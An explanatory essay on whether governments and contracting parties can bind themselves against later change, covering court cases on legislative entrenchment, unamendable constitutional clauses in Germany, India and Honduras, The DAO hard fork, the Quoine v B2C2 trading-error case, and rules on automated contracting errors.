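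American states have constitutions that limit their legislatures, but their courts usually reach Blackstone's result for ordinary laws. In 2000 South Carolina's legislature agreed to take the Confederate flag down from the dome of the State House. To get enough votes, it also barred public bodies from removing war monuments or renaming streets and parks that honoured historical figures, and it required a two-thirds vote in each house to change that ban. In *Pinckney v. Peeler* (2021), the South Carolina Supreme Court struck down the two-thirds requirement and kept the rest. The court reasoned that the legislature has full power to make and repeal laws unless a constitution limits it, so an ordinary law cannot add a limit. Nobody had yet tried to repeal the ban, but the court thought the requirement might have discouraged attempts.

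The ruling lets South Carolina correct a mistake more easily, but it also makes compromise harder. Some legislators gave up the flag in exchange for a ban that would be hard to repeal, and a simple majority can now repeal it. Legislators who know this will ask for something else in their next bargain, or refuse to make one.

### When a government has made a contract

American courts protect a legislature's contracts from later legislatures more firmly than they protect its laws. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres to land companies for $500,000, and nearly all the legislators who voted for the sale had a stake in it. Voters replaced them, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. By then the companies had sold much of the land to other people. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia could not take land back from buyers who had known nothing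 of the corruption. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a legislature can repeal its predecessor's laws but cannot take away rights people have already acquired under them. He relied partly on the Constitution's Contracts Clause, which forbids states to impair contracts.

Georgia had a strong reason to undo the sale, but it was in much the same position as a private owner whose agent had taken a bribe. Such an owner could recover the land from the briber, but usually not from an innocent later buyer.

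In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), however, the US Supreme Court ruled against a lottery company. In 1867 Mississippi had granted the company a 25-year charter in return for $5,000, a tax of $1,000 a year and a share of ticket sales. A year later the state adopted a constitution that banned all lotteries, including those it had already authorised. The company argued that its charter was a contract. The court upheld the ban because a legislature cannot bargain away the state's "police power", its power to protect things like public health and morals. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Stone v. Mississippi (1880)* (2006), Chief Justice Morrison Waite treated the charter as a licence that the state could withdraw, and thought that even the people could not sell the police power.

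The US Supreme Court still allowed states to make irrevocable grants of property that did not impair their authority to govern, so Georgia's buyers would have kept their land. Future lottery companies would presumably pay less for a charter that the state could cancel after a year. People who bought land or bonds from a state faced less risk, provided that courts did not excuse every broken promise as a protection of public health or morals.

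*United States v. Winstar* (1996) shows another way to divide the loss. In the 1980s many American savings banks were failing, and the federal insurance fund could not afford to pay all their depositors. Regulators persuaded healthier banks to take over the failing ones. If a failing bank owed $100 million and had assets of $80 million, the buyer could count the missing $20 million as an asset called goodwill and write it off over many years. Without this permission, the buyer might immediately have had too little capital to stay in business. In 1989 Congress stopped banks from counting goodwill this way, and regulators then seized two of the three banks that brought the case.

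The US Supreme Court held that the government was liable for damages. The leading opinion read the contracts as promises to cover the banks' losses if the rules changed, not to leave the rules alone. Congress could therefore tighten banking rules, but taxpayers had to compensate the banks that had relied on the old ones. Under this approach, a later legislature can still change the law if it thinks the change is worth paying the damages. In *Stone*, by contrast, the company had no contract right to enforce.

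### The case for letting legislatures bind themselves

Posner and Vermeule argue that American law should drop the rule against entrenchment. Their main example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority can lift the ban. A later majority might first repeal the two-thirds clause and then the ban. The drafters can prevent this by requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal the clause too. A later majority might also evade the law, for example by ordering park police to ignore cyclists, but courts already have to recognise evasion of other laws.

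The strongest benefit they describe is credibility. A government can borrow more cheaply if lenders know that its successor would need a supermajority to repudiate the debt. Suppose lenders want an average return of 2% on a one-year loan and would lose everything in a repudiation. If they think the chance of repudiation is 10%, they will charge about 13% interest. If requiring a two-thirds vote reduces that chance to 1%, they will charge about 3%.

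Entrenchment could also let a government bind later legislatures in a way they would prefer. A government that wants to deter an enemy might station troops abroad because bringing them home would be politically difficult. Its successors might rather inherit a large military budget that only two-thirds of the legislature could cut. Entrenchment also keeps legislatures from reopening settled disputes. When Thomas Jefferson suggested that laws and constitutions should expire with each generation, James Madison replied that property rights would lapse with them and that violent struggles would follow.

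In reply to the objection that each legislature should have equal power, Posner and Vermeule point to sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a fixed date. Nobody thinks these clauses are unconstitutional, even though a later legislature has to act to keep the law. They also compare the bicycle ban with a decision to replace the park's smooth paths with gravel. Either would keep bicycles out, and a later majority might be unable to afford new paths. They ask why a legislature that may change the park physically may not also change the voting rule.

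The comparison leaves out the cost of gravel. The earlier legislature has to pay for the gravel, so it has a reason to consider whether it really wants to keep bicycles out, and the later one can pay to remove the gravel if it cares enough. A two-thirds clause costs almost nothing to write, and a 60% majority cannot pay to remove it, however much the change is worth.

### Who could enforce the clause

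To make legislatures more careful, *Symmetric Entrenchment* (Rappaport and McGinnis, 2003) proposes that they normally be allowed to entrench a law only if it passes by the same supermajority needed to repeal it. Without this rule, 55 members of a 100-seat legislature could pass a law and require 67 votes to repeal it. After an election, 66 members might oppose the law and be unable to remove it. The rule would also let 34 members preserve a law that once had 67 supporters, but Rappaport and McGinnis think that requiring broad support at the start would improve such laws enough to compensate for this danger. They regard symmetry as a test of good entrenchment, but still think that the US Constitution forbids Congress to entrench ordinary laws.

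Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched law against a later legislature. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, thinks this omission makes their argument incoherent. He also worries that entrenchment would be unfair to later generations and that special interests would use it to protect their gains. On special interests, Posner and Vermeule reply that a group whose law is secure has less reason to keep lobbying. Less lobbying may save money, but the public is then stuck with the law.

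Law professors John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky also fear that a radical majority could keep its influence long after voters had removed it. Posner and Vermeule see this as a fear of democracy in general, since such a majority could also give away the treasury or abolish the armed forces. But a later legislature could adopt a better policy at once even with an empty treasury, whereas it may have to keep following a bad policy that was entrenched.

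Doran doubts that Congress could bind its successors. Each house decides its own procedures, so if a later Congress ignored a clause requiring a two-thirds vote to change a law, it would treat its own new law as valid. He distinguishes binding successors, which he calls "hard" entrenchment, from "soft" entrenchment, which only makes change more difficult. In 2011 Congress set ten years of spending limits, with automatic cuts if it exceeded them. It then relaxed the limits two years at a time for 2014 through 2019.

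Posner and Vermeule's best example of entrenchment that worked was the Senate rule requiring 60 votes to end a debate, which also restricts changes to itself. But in 2013 and 2017 simple majorities reinterpreted the rule so that it no longer applied to nominations. This supports Doran's view that such a rule lasts only while the majority chooses to respect it. Politicians can also protect a policy less formally, such as by changing who can vote or transferring decisions to courts and agencies (Levinson and Sachs 2015).

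### Parts of a constitution that nobody may amend

Most constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws are to repeal, and some declare certain parts unamendable. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, by the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, reports such clauses in 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013. These percentages show that drafters have come to favor such clauses, but not how often the clauses have prevented anything.

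Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 is one of the best-known limits on what later parliaments may change. Parliament can amend most of the Basic Law by a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into federal states, the states' basic role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Those principles include human dignity, democracy and the rule that public authority comes from the people through elections. Parliament remains free to change much of the detail. In 1970, for example, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that allowed secret surveillance and let a body appointed by parliament review it instead of a court.

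An unamendable rule may protect people's ability to revise other rules. A constitution that permanently guarantees regular elections stops later voters from abolishing elections, but it preserves their means of changing everything else. Fixing a tax rate forever also takes away a choice, without protecting voters' ability to make other choices. European consumer law works like the elections guarantee when it stops buyers from waiving their right to withdraw. Under Blackstone's rule, too, Parliament can change any law but cannot give up its power to change laws later.

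Without such a limit, a majority can use the amendment procedure to prevent later amendments. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's government make laws on its own. The vote met the two-thirds majority required to amend the constitution, though the government had arrested many of its opponents and was threatening others. An unamendable clause would probably not have stopped a government willing to use this much force. It might do more against a milder abuse, such as a parliament postponing an election to stay in office, as Britain's did in 1716.

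Not every permanent rule about procedure preserves the ability to revise earlier decisions. Article V of the US Constitution provides that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. California has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming, but each elects two senators. The provision governs how the country makes laws, and it also gives small states a permanent advantage. A rule that guarantees everyone another election is easier to defend than one that guarantees a particular group more power in it. Germany's clause also protects more than the ability to revise decisions, because it preserves the division into federal states, which a country doesn't need in order to hold free elections.

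### India's basic structure doctrine

A court usually decides whether an amendment violates a permanent rule. The Indian constitution did not declare any of its provisions unamendable. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the head of a Hindu monastery challenged land reforms and the amendments that protected them. The Supreme Court held, seven to six, that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its basic structure. The judges in the majority did not agree on a complete list of what this structure contained, but their examples included democracy, secularism and the separation of powers.

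The Supreme Court soon used the doctrine to protect the courts' role in elections. In June 1975 a court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to Parliament for breaches of electoral law. Her government declared an emergency, and Parliament passed an amendment that barred courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment, although it upheld her election under electoral laws that Parliament had changed retroactively.

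The objection that judges now decide what may never change looks much stronger in a case from 2015. Parliament had amended the constitution to create a commission for choosing senior judges, whose members would include the law minister and two others from outside the judiciary. The Supreme Court struck the amendment down, ruling that it threatened judicial independence. This kept a system in which senior judges largely choose new ones. Independent judges may well be necessary for fair elections, but the court used a doctrine it had created to decide who controls appointments to the court, and only a later bench of judges could reverse that decision.

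The force of the objection depends partly on how often courts use the power. Courts in Turkey, Brazil and the Czech Republic can also invalidate amendments, according to *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*. Germany's constitutional court accepted early on that one part of a constitution might be void for conflicting with another, but *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution* notes that the court has never declared a constitutional provision unconstitutional. A court that intervenes only when an amendment threatens elections leaves most decisions to voters. But the vaguer the protected principles are, the more voters have to trust the court not to go further.

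### Honduras and the ban on proposing a change

The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to a single four-year term. It also prohibited amending the limit, and it removed anyone who tried to change it from office and barred them for ten years. I-CONnect's *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* describes these as separate layers of protection. Another article took away the citizenship of people who promoted re-election.

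President Manuel Zelaya, who took office in 2006, wanted an assembly to write a new constitution. Landau (2015) recounts in *Honduras* that Zelaya's opponents accused him of trying to remove the term limit, which he never admitted. Courts ruled that a public vote on the assembly would be illegal, but Zelaya kept preparing for it. On 28 June 2009 soldiers forced him onto a plane to Costa Rica, and Congress, which had no power to remove him, declared that he had lost his office by violating the ban. An analysis that Landau co-wrote for the country's truth commission concluded that Zelaya, Congress and the military had all broken the constitution.

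The term limit lasted only six more years. In 2012 Congress illegally replaced four of the five judges on the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. A former president and 15 legislators, almost all of them legislators from the ruling National Party, then challenged the limit, according to the *Report on Term-Limits Part I*. On 22 April 2015 the chamber set aside the limit and the clause that made it unamendable. Fox News' *Almost 6 years after coup, Honduras high court voids ban* reported that the judges first voted 5–0, but one changed his vote later that day.

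The judges reasoned that punishing people for promoting re-election violated free speech, and that banning re-election conflicted with international human rights, I-CONnect reported. Landau finds the free-speech point partly fair but the rest of the reasoning very weak. Courts elsewhere had protected original constitutions by striking down amendments, but the Honduran court set aside part of the original constitution itself. The court also suggested that the country no longer needed the term limit, only six years after the crisis over it. World Politics Review's *Term-Limit Ruling Is Another Nail in the Coffin of Honduran Democracy* warned that the decision could keep President Juan Orlando Hernández in power. He won a second term in a disputed election in 2017.

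A term limit can protect revisability, because a president who stays for decades may gain enough control over officials and courts to make elections meaningless. In Landau's example, Colombia's constitutional court stopped a referendum in 2010 that would have let President Álvaro Uribe run for a third consecutive term. But Honduras did not need to punish proposals to keep its term limit, because it had already banned amending it. People who cannot argue against a rule also have little chance of finding out whether it is a mistake. The ban on proposals also gave Zelaya's opponents a pretext for removing him. None of the layers helped once one party had chosen most of the judges who interpreted them.

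### Whether a limit on amendment can be amended

Most unamendable clauses do not expressly protect themselves from amendment. Roznai (2014) concludes that legislatures can in practice amend such clauses. A parliament could first repeal the clause and then change what it protected, much as the later majority in Posner and Vermeule's example could first repeal the two-thirds rule for bicycles. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law does not expressly protect itself either, but many German lawyers think it does so implicitly, because otherwise a parliament with enough votes to amend the constitution could get round it in two steps. Posner and Vermeule make the same point about the guarantee of equal votes in the US Senate, which would hardly have reassured small states if an ordinary amendment could remove it.

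In 1976 India's Parliament passed an amendment declaring that its power to amend the constitution had no limits and that no court could review how it used that power. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980), holding that the limit on the power to amend was itself part of the basic structure, so Parliament could not use a limited power to give itself an unlimited one. The ruling blocks the two-step route, but it relies on a limit that the court had found in the constitution only seven years earlier.

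Even a clause that protects itself from amendment cannot guarantee that the constitution will survive. Under Article 146, the Basic Law ceases to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers often defend limits on amendment by saying that parliament has only a delegated power to amend, while the people keep the power to start again. On this view, the people can still revise an unamendable rule, but to correct one mistake they would have to reopen the whole constitution, and they might lose other protections in the process.

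### Flexibility and how long constitutions last

Countries replace their constitutions quite often. Using historical data from around the world, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. (The publisher's blurb gives nine years, which looks like a misprint.) Coincidentally, Jefferson thought that laws and constitutions should expire after 19 years.

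Wars and other crises make replacement more likely. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a 2007 draft by the three researchers, also treats ambitious leaders as a main threat. But design seems to matter too. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* concludes that flexibility, specificity and inclusion can help a constitution last. If people can amend a rule that no longer works, they have less reason to discard the rest.

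Ginsburg and Melton applied this argument to Norway, whose constitution dates from 1814. They attributed its long life to how easily Norway can amend it, and argued that people will have to replace a constitution that is too rigid. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports their finding that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100. That number makes constitutions look more fragile than they are, because one adopted after 1914 could not have reached 100 by then.

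The evidence does not prove that flexibility makes constitutions last longer. A peaceful country with stable parties may find it easier both to agree on amendments and to keep its constitution. The US Constitution is even older than Norway's and very hard to amend, though American courts have changed how it works by reinterpreting it. It is also not always desirable for a constitution to last, since it can last because it protects the people in power.

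Flexible constitutions can still constrain governments. Using data from democratic countries and American states, Versteeg and Zackin find that many democracies have long, detailed constitutions that they amend often. Detailed instructions leave officials less room for interpretation, and frequent amendment lets voters update those instructions. These findings challenge the idea that a central purpose of constitutions is to protect broad principles from change.

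Norway lets parliament amend the constitution, but only after a delay. Legislators have to propose an amendment well before a general election, and parliament can vote on it only after that election, when it needs a two-thirds majority. A party that wins one election by surprise therefore can't rewrite the constitution before voters have had another chance to vote that party out. Urgent corrections may also have to wait for years.

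## Self-executing contracts and their reversal: The DAO and Quoine v B2C2

A buyer who regrets a purchase can refuse to pay, and a government that regrets a treaty can stop complying with it. Even if they have no right to do this, the other side has to sue or put up with it. A smart contract removes this option because it is a program that carries out an agreement's terms automatically. Smart contracts usually run on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep and check together so that nobody controls it alone.

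### How a program removes the chance to stop

Bushansky's *Smart Contracts* describes the usual arrangement. One party writes an offer as code and puts it on the blockchain along with the digital assets being offered. That party cannot change or withdraw the offer until it expires. Anyone can accept by sending what the code requires, and the program makes the exchange at once. Neither side has to perform first, so neither has to trust the other. Nick Szabo, an early theorist of smart contracts, called this "proactive security", because the parties make a breach impossible or too expensive instead of suing after one. The arrangement works only for things that exist on a blockchain, such as cryptocurrencies, so a program could pay a carpenter for a desk but could not make the carpenter build it.

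In the earlier example of the buyer and the supplier, a smart contract could hold the buyer's 75 and release it on delivery. This would solve the hold-up problem, because the buyer could no longer threaten to withhold the money. But the buyer also could not back out after learning that the item was worth only 20. Under an ordinary contract, a buyer who backed out before the supplier had spent anything would usually owe the supplier's lost profit of 15. The smart contract would pay the supplier the full 75 on delivery, leaving the buyer 55 worse off. The parties could write an exit into the code, but they would have to think of it in advance.

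Gerhardt and Thaw, in *Bot Contracts*, compare a smart contract to two friends agreeing to press the button that unlocks a car. Pressing it again may lock the car, but it doesn't change the fact that the car was open. They conclude that no court can reverse such a transaction, even if one party induced it by fraud. This is slightly overstated, because a court can order a person to send back what they received. But the court has to know who that person is, and the person must still have the assets or be able to pay. A victim of fraud may therefore have a good legal claim but no practical way to collect.

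### The attack on The DAO

The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) was an investment fund without managers that ran on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. The team behind the German company Slock.it set it up in 2016, and about 11,000 backers put in more than $150 million in ether within 28 days, according to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*. This was roughly 15% of all the ether in existence.

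The DAO's "split" function was meant to let backers leave safely by moving their share into a new fund, called a child DAO. Ethereum itself worked as designed, but The DAO's program paid out the share before it recorded the payment. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited this by calling the function again from inside the first call, so the program kept paying out the same share. The attacker took nearly four million ether, then worth about $50 million.

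The attacker could not spend the ether yet because the code kept money in a new child DAO for about 27 days, which SiliconANGLE (2016) described as a precaution against rapid withdrawals. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the rest of The DAO's ether into their own fund so that nobody else could steal it. Hacking Distributed (2016), a computer science blog, put its original value at about $100 million.

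Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin announced the attack the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), which also proposed a "soft fork". Miners, whose computers processed Ethereum's transactions, would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child funds. This would not undo any past transaction, but it would stop the attacker from withdrawing the money while people discussed whether to return it.

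Two days before the soft fork was due to start on 30 June, Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that the new software had its own flaw. Anyone could make miners run large amounts of code without paying the usual fee, which could slow the network and keep out legitimate transactions. The remaining option was a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's rules that older software would not accept.

### The vote and the two chains

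Wilcke's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) set out the plan on 15 July. At block 1,920,000 of the blockchain, the new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its child funds to a recovery contract. Backers could then exchange every 100 DAO tokens for one ether.

Ethereum's developers held an online poll, carbonvote, which weighted each vote by the voter's ether holdings. The poll decided only whether the developers' main program would adopt the fork by default, and miners could still choose either version. The developers planned to count the votes about four days before the fork. Wilcke wrote that time limits required quick action, that the foundation supporting Ethereum could not decide alone, and that "no decision is the right one".

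The fork took place on 20 July. About 12 million ether moved to the recovery contract, and roughly 85% of miners were working on the new chain, as Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016). The attacker's 27 days had run out by then, but this only allowed the attacker to begin the process of withdrawing the ether.

The Ethereum Foundation's technical specification, *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, describes the fork as a transfer of ether from a list of accounts to a new contract. The developers did not rewind the blockchain, so everyone else's transactions since the attack stayed in place. Fortune (2016) called the fork a full rollback of the malicious transactions, which describes only the result for the backers.

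A minority rejected the change and kept running the old chain, which later became known as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had held ether before the fork now had the same amount on both chains. On the old chain, the attacker also kept the ether they had taken. The foundation put its resources into the new chain, citing the poll and the number of applications that had moved there (Buterin 2016, *Onward from the Hard Fork*).

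### Whether the reversal was right

The argument for the fork resembles the usual argument for undoing a contract after a mistake. Backers had agreed to let people withdraw their own shares, and nobody would have knowingly agreed to let one person withdraw the same share repeatedly. The money had also not reached anyone who had innocently accepted it as payment, so The DAO's backers, unlike Georgia in *Fletcher v. Peck*, could recover it without taking it from innocent buyers.

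Opponents could answer that people used Ethereum because nobody was supposed to be able to do this. If most miners can agree to empty one account, every other account is safe only as long as they choose not to empty it. Szilágyi noted in *DAO Wars* (2016) that a week after the attack, people still disagreed over "whether there's even a problem to fix". On the view that the code was the whole agreement, the attacker had only done what the agreement allowed.

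A remedy that needs the support of most of a network is also available only to some victims. The DAO held so much ether that thousands of people wanted it back, and many could presumably vote in the poll with other ether they owned. A person who loses $500 to a similar flaw will not get a hard fork. Buterin's first notice had advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into one contract for the time being. He made an exception for systems whose value depended on social consensus outside Ethereum, because their users could agree to correct an error.

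The fork probably damaged Ethereum's credibility less than a power to reverse any transaction would have, because it took five weeks of public argument and people who objected could stay on the old chain. But the same features would make a fork a poor way to correct ordinary mistakes.

The reversal could not have happened without the delays built into The DAO's code. Bitcoin Magazine quoted Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, who was glad the designers had included them because they gave users, miners and developers time to decide what to do. In that time they found that their first remedy was faulty and wrote another. If the attacker had been able to sell the ether on 17 June, the fork would have had to either take it from the buyers or leave it with them.

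The delay was not enough, because the contract gave nobody the power to cancel the withdrawal during those 27 days. A post in Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) argues that smart contracts need escape hatches. Programmers could, for example, let a group of trustees freeze a contract during a waiting period. Users would then have to trust the trustees not to freeze honest transactions, the kind of trust that smart contracts were meant to make unnecessary.

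### Trades at 250 times the market price

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, concerned a cryptocurrency exchange operator, Quoine, that did have the technical power to reverse trades. Quoine's own program also did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, placing standing offers to buy and sell so that others could always trade.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but did not update this program to match. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped making new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April few offers were left. This distorted the platform's estimate of what two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, could repay on ether they had borrowed. The platform automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available.

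The best price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its program normally worked out prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program would keep running if there were too few offers. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received about 3,093 bitcoin.

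The platform settled the trades immediately, although the two customers did not have that much bitcoin and ended up with negative balances. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". A risk statement on its website said Quoine might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it. The court also refused to read a similar power into the contract, because it would have contradicted the term on irreversibility. Quoine therefore had to show that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake.

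In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of the mistake. If the other party only should have known, the contract can be voidable only if that party also acted unconscionably. No person on either side knew about these trades when the programs made them, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted, and at what time.

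### The programmer's knowledge

Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer knew. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so each could do only what its programmer had set it to do. The judges considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They included the period after he wrote it because a trader might discover a fault and deliberately leave the program running to profit from it.

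They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had twice lowered the fallback price, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, but he did not believe it could only result from a mistake. He had chosen a level that he thought would not trigger an automatic halt on the platform, which the trial judge took as evidence that he thought such trades could go through.

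The morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine argued that the email proved he knew there had been a mistake. The majority said that his knowledge after the trades was irrelevant, and that a man who had planned to exploit such an error would hardly have reacted like this.

The majority also doubted that the buyers had made the kind of mistake that could undo a contract. Both programs had worked as designed. The buyers had wrongly assumed that the platform would not fail, which was a mistake about the circumstances of the contract rather than its terms. The parties had agreed to trade without reviewing each deal, and the majority saw no reason to give them "another last look" afterwards.

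Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much since the trades that doing so would have caused it substantial hardship. B2C2 was left with a claim for damages.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that the buyers had not been mistaken about a term, but he would still have let Quoine cancel the trades under the more flexible rules of equity. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. Any such trader would have seen that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen saw this as soon as he looked.

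Mance thought the majority's test demanded too much foresight. Under it, Boonen would have had to predict this particular failure or believe that every possible trade at the fallback price would be a mistake. A court judging a deal between people would consider the market at the time, and Mance did not see why it should ignore the market when programs made the deal. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords". Quoine had been careless, but Mance pointed out that a mouse could have caused the same trades by eating through a cable. In his view, this carelessness did not justify giving B2C2 a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars.

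The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, and it gives exchanges a strong reason to maintain their systems and write clear terms. But it puts a programmer who works out that only a broken system would accept an extreme price in a weaker position than one who never considers the question. A court can reduce this problem by asking what the programmer should have known, but it must then also find unconscionable conduct.

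Mance's rule works well at 250 times the market price, when nobody can suggest an innocent explanation. It would be harder to apply at three times the market price during a real panic, so a firm willing to sell when others had withdrawn would not know whether its sales would stand.

His argument also depends on how quickly someone notices the error. He stressed that reversing the trades would not have harmed anyone, including B2C2, and he would have protected an innocent buyer who had paid a normal price for the bitcoin. But B2C2's program began selling the bitcoin within a day, whereas The DAO's code had held the attacker's ether in place for weeks. By the time Quoine reversed the trades, the program had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. B2C2 did not rely on this at trial, so the judges did not have to decide whether the sales should have prevented the reversal.

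An exchange can avoid much of this dispute by publishing a rule in advance, such as one that gives it an hour to cancel any trade made at more than twice the market price. Traders would then know which trades might be cancelled and could wait an hour before relying on them. Quoine's risk statement described a similar power, but Quoine failed to make it part of the contract.

### American and United Nations rules on errors

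The majority's test would be hard to apply to an AI agent whose programmers cannot predict its output, because what they knew may have little bearing on a particular deal. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. Legislators have written some rules for automated dealing that do not depend on a programmer's state of mind.

In the United States, 49 states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error, such as ordering 100 mugs instead of one, while dealing with another party's automated system can avoid the transaction if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this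 rule.

A seller can prevent most of these claims by showing customers the order and asking them to confirm it. The right therefore burdens sellers less than the European right to withdraw within 14 days, which applies even when the buyer made no error.

Section 10 also covers parties that have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. If one party fails to use the procedure and it would have caught the error, the other may be able to avoid the transaction. This rule can protect companies as well as individuals.

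In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood apply section 10 to AI shopping assistants. They argue that customers could reverse an assistant's mistaken purchase if the assistant gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and they advise companies to let customers review purchases before they become final. They also call the law in this area largely untested. A court might read the section more narrowly, because it refers to an error that the individual made while dealing with someone else's system. If an assistant books Paris, France, instead of Paris, Texas, the assistant made the error, and it was working for the customer.

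In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, with a rule that more clearly covers errors by the system itself. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to decide who is responsible for an automated system's action. If they don't, the model law attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

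Article 8 is an optional provision that limits the effect of attribution. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article applies both to deterministic programs and to AI systems with less predictable output. The drafters considered a separate rule for determining a party's state of mind, perhaps from how the system was designed and deployed, but left that question to judges.

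Article 8 might not have settled the dispute between Quoine and B2C2. The buyers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but B2C2's staff learned of the trades only the next morning. The article leaves unclear whether a court should ask what the staff should have known during the night or what they would have known if they had been watching. This is close to the question that divided the Singapore judges. The parties can also agree to exclude the article, and B2C2 would have argued that the term on irreversibility excluded it. The guide makes clear that exchanges can keep their own rules for reversing erroneous trades.

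The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports on a newer model law meant to make enactment easier for Commonwealth members.

### The European rule on stopping a smart contract

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, a 2023 regulation on access to data, sets requirements for the smart contract programs that carry out agreements to share data. Among other things, the vendor must control access to the program, keep records of its code and transactions, and include a way to stop or interrupt it safely (Taylor Wessing). If there is no vendor, these duties fall on the business that deploys the contract for others.

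A stop function resembles termination more than rescission, because it prevents further transactions but does not reverse earlier ones. A rule like Article 36 would not have covered The DAO, which was not a data-sharing agreement. But a stop function might have limited the theft, which was still going on when Buterin announced it. B2C2's trades took place overnight, so someone would have had to be awake and watching to stop them.

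In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, supported the deletion in a policy paper that called the article impracticable. One difficulty is that someone must have the power to stop the program, and the other party must trust that person not to use it to escape a bad bargain. A draft opinion for the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament (2026) took up the deletion in June 2026. Article 36 was still in place the following month, when the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that the EU's governments were still negotiating their version of the package.

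## Contracts that either party may leave for a set price

A stop function works only if both sides trust whoever controls it. Parties can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance what each must pay to leave. Contract law works somewhat like this, because courts usually order a party that breaks a contract to pay money rather than to perform.

### Paying instead of performing

The usual award for breach of contract is expectation damages. These put the injured party in as good a position as performance would have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* explains. The UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) says that English courts ordinarily refuse to order performance if damages would be adequate. The main exceptions are sales of unique things such as land or ships. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes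 wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only a prediction that "you must pay damages if you do not keep it".

Some economists went further and argued that the law should encourage people to break contracts when breaking them creates more value than keeping them. *Efficient Breach* (Klass 2014) illustrates the theory with a seller who makes goods for $8 a unit and has agreed to sell them for $10. The buyer would profit by $2 on each unit. Before delivery, a third party offers the seller $13 a unit, and the seller cannot make enough for both. If the seller breaks the contract and pays the buyer $2 a unit in damages, it makes a profit of $3 a unit instead of $2. The buyer is no worse off, and the goods go to someone who can make more from them.

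If the third party offered only $11, the seller would keep $1 after paying damages, so it would deliver to the buyer. The same reasoning applies when costs rise. At a cost of $11 a unit, the seller loses $1 by performing and $2 by breaking the contract, so it performs. At $13 it would lose $3 by performing, so it pays the damages instead. In each case the seller leaves only if it gains more than the buyer loses.

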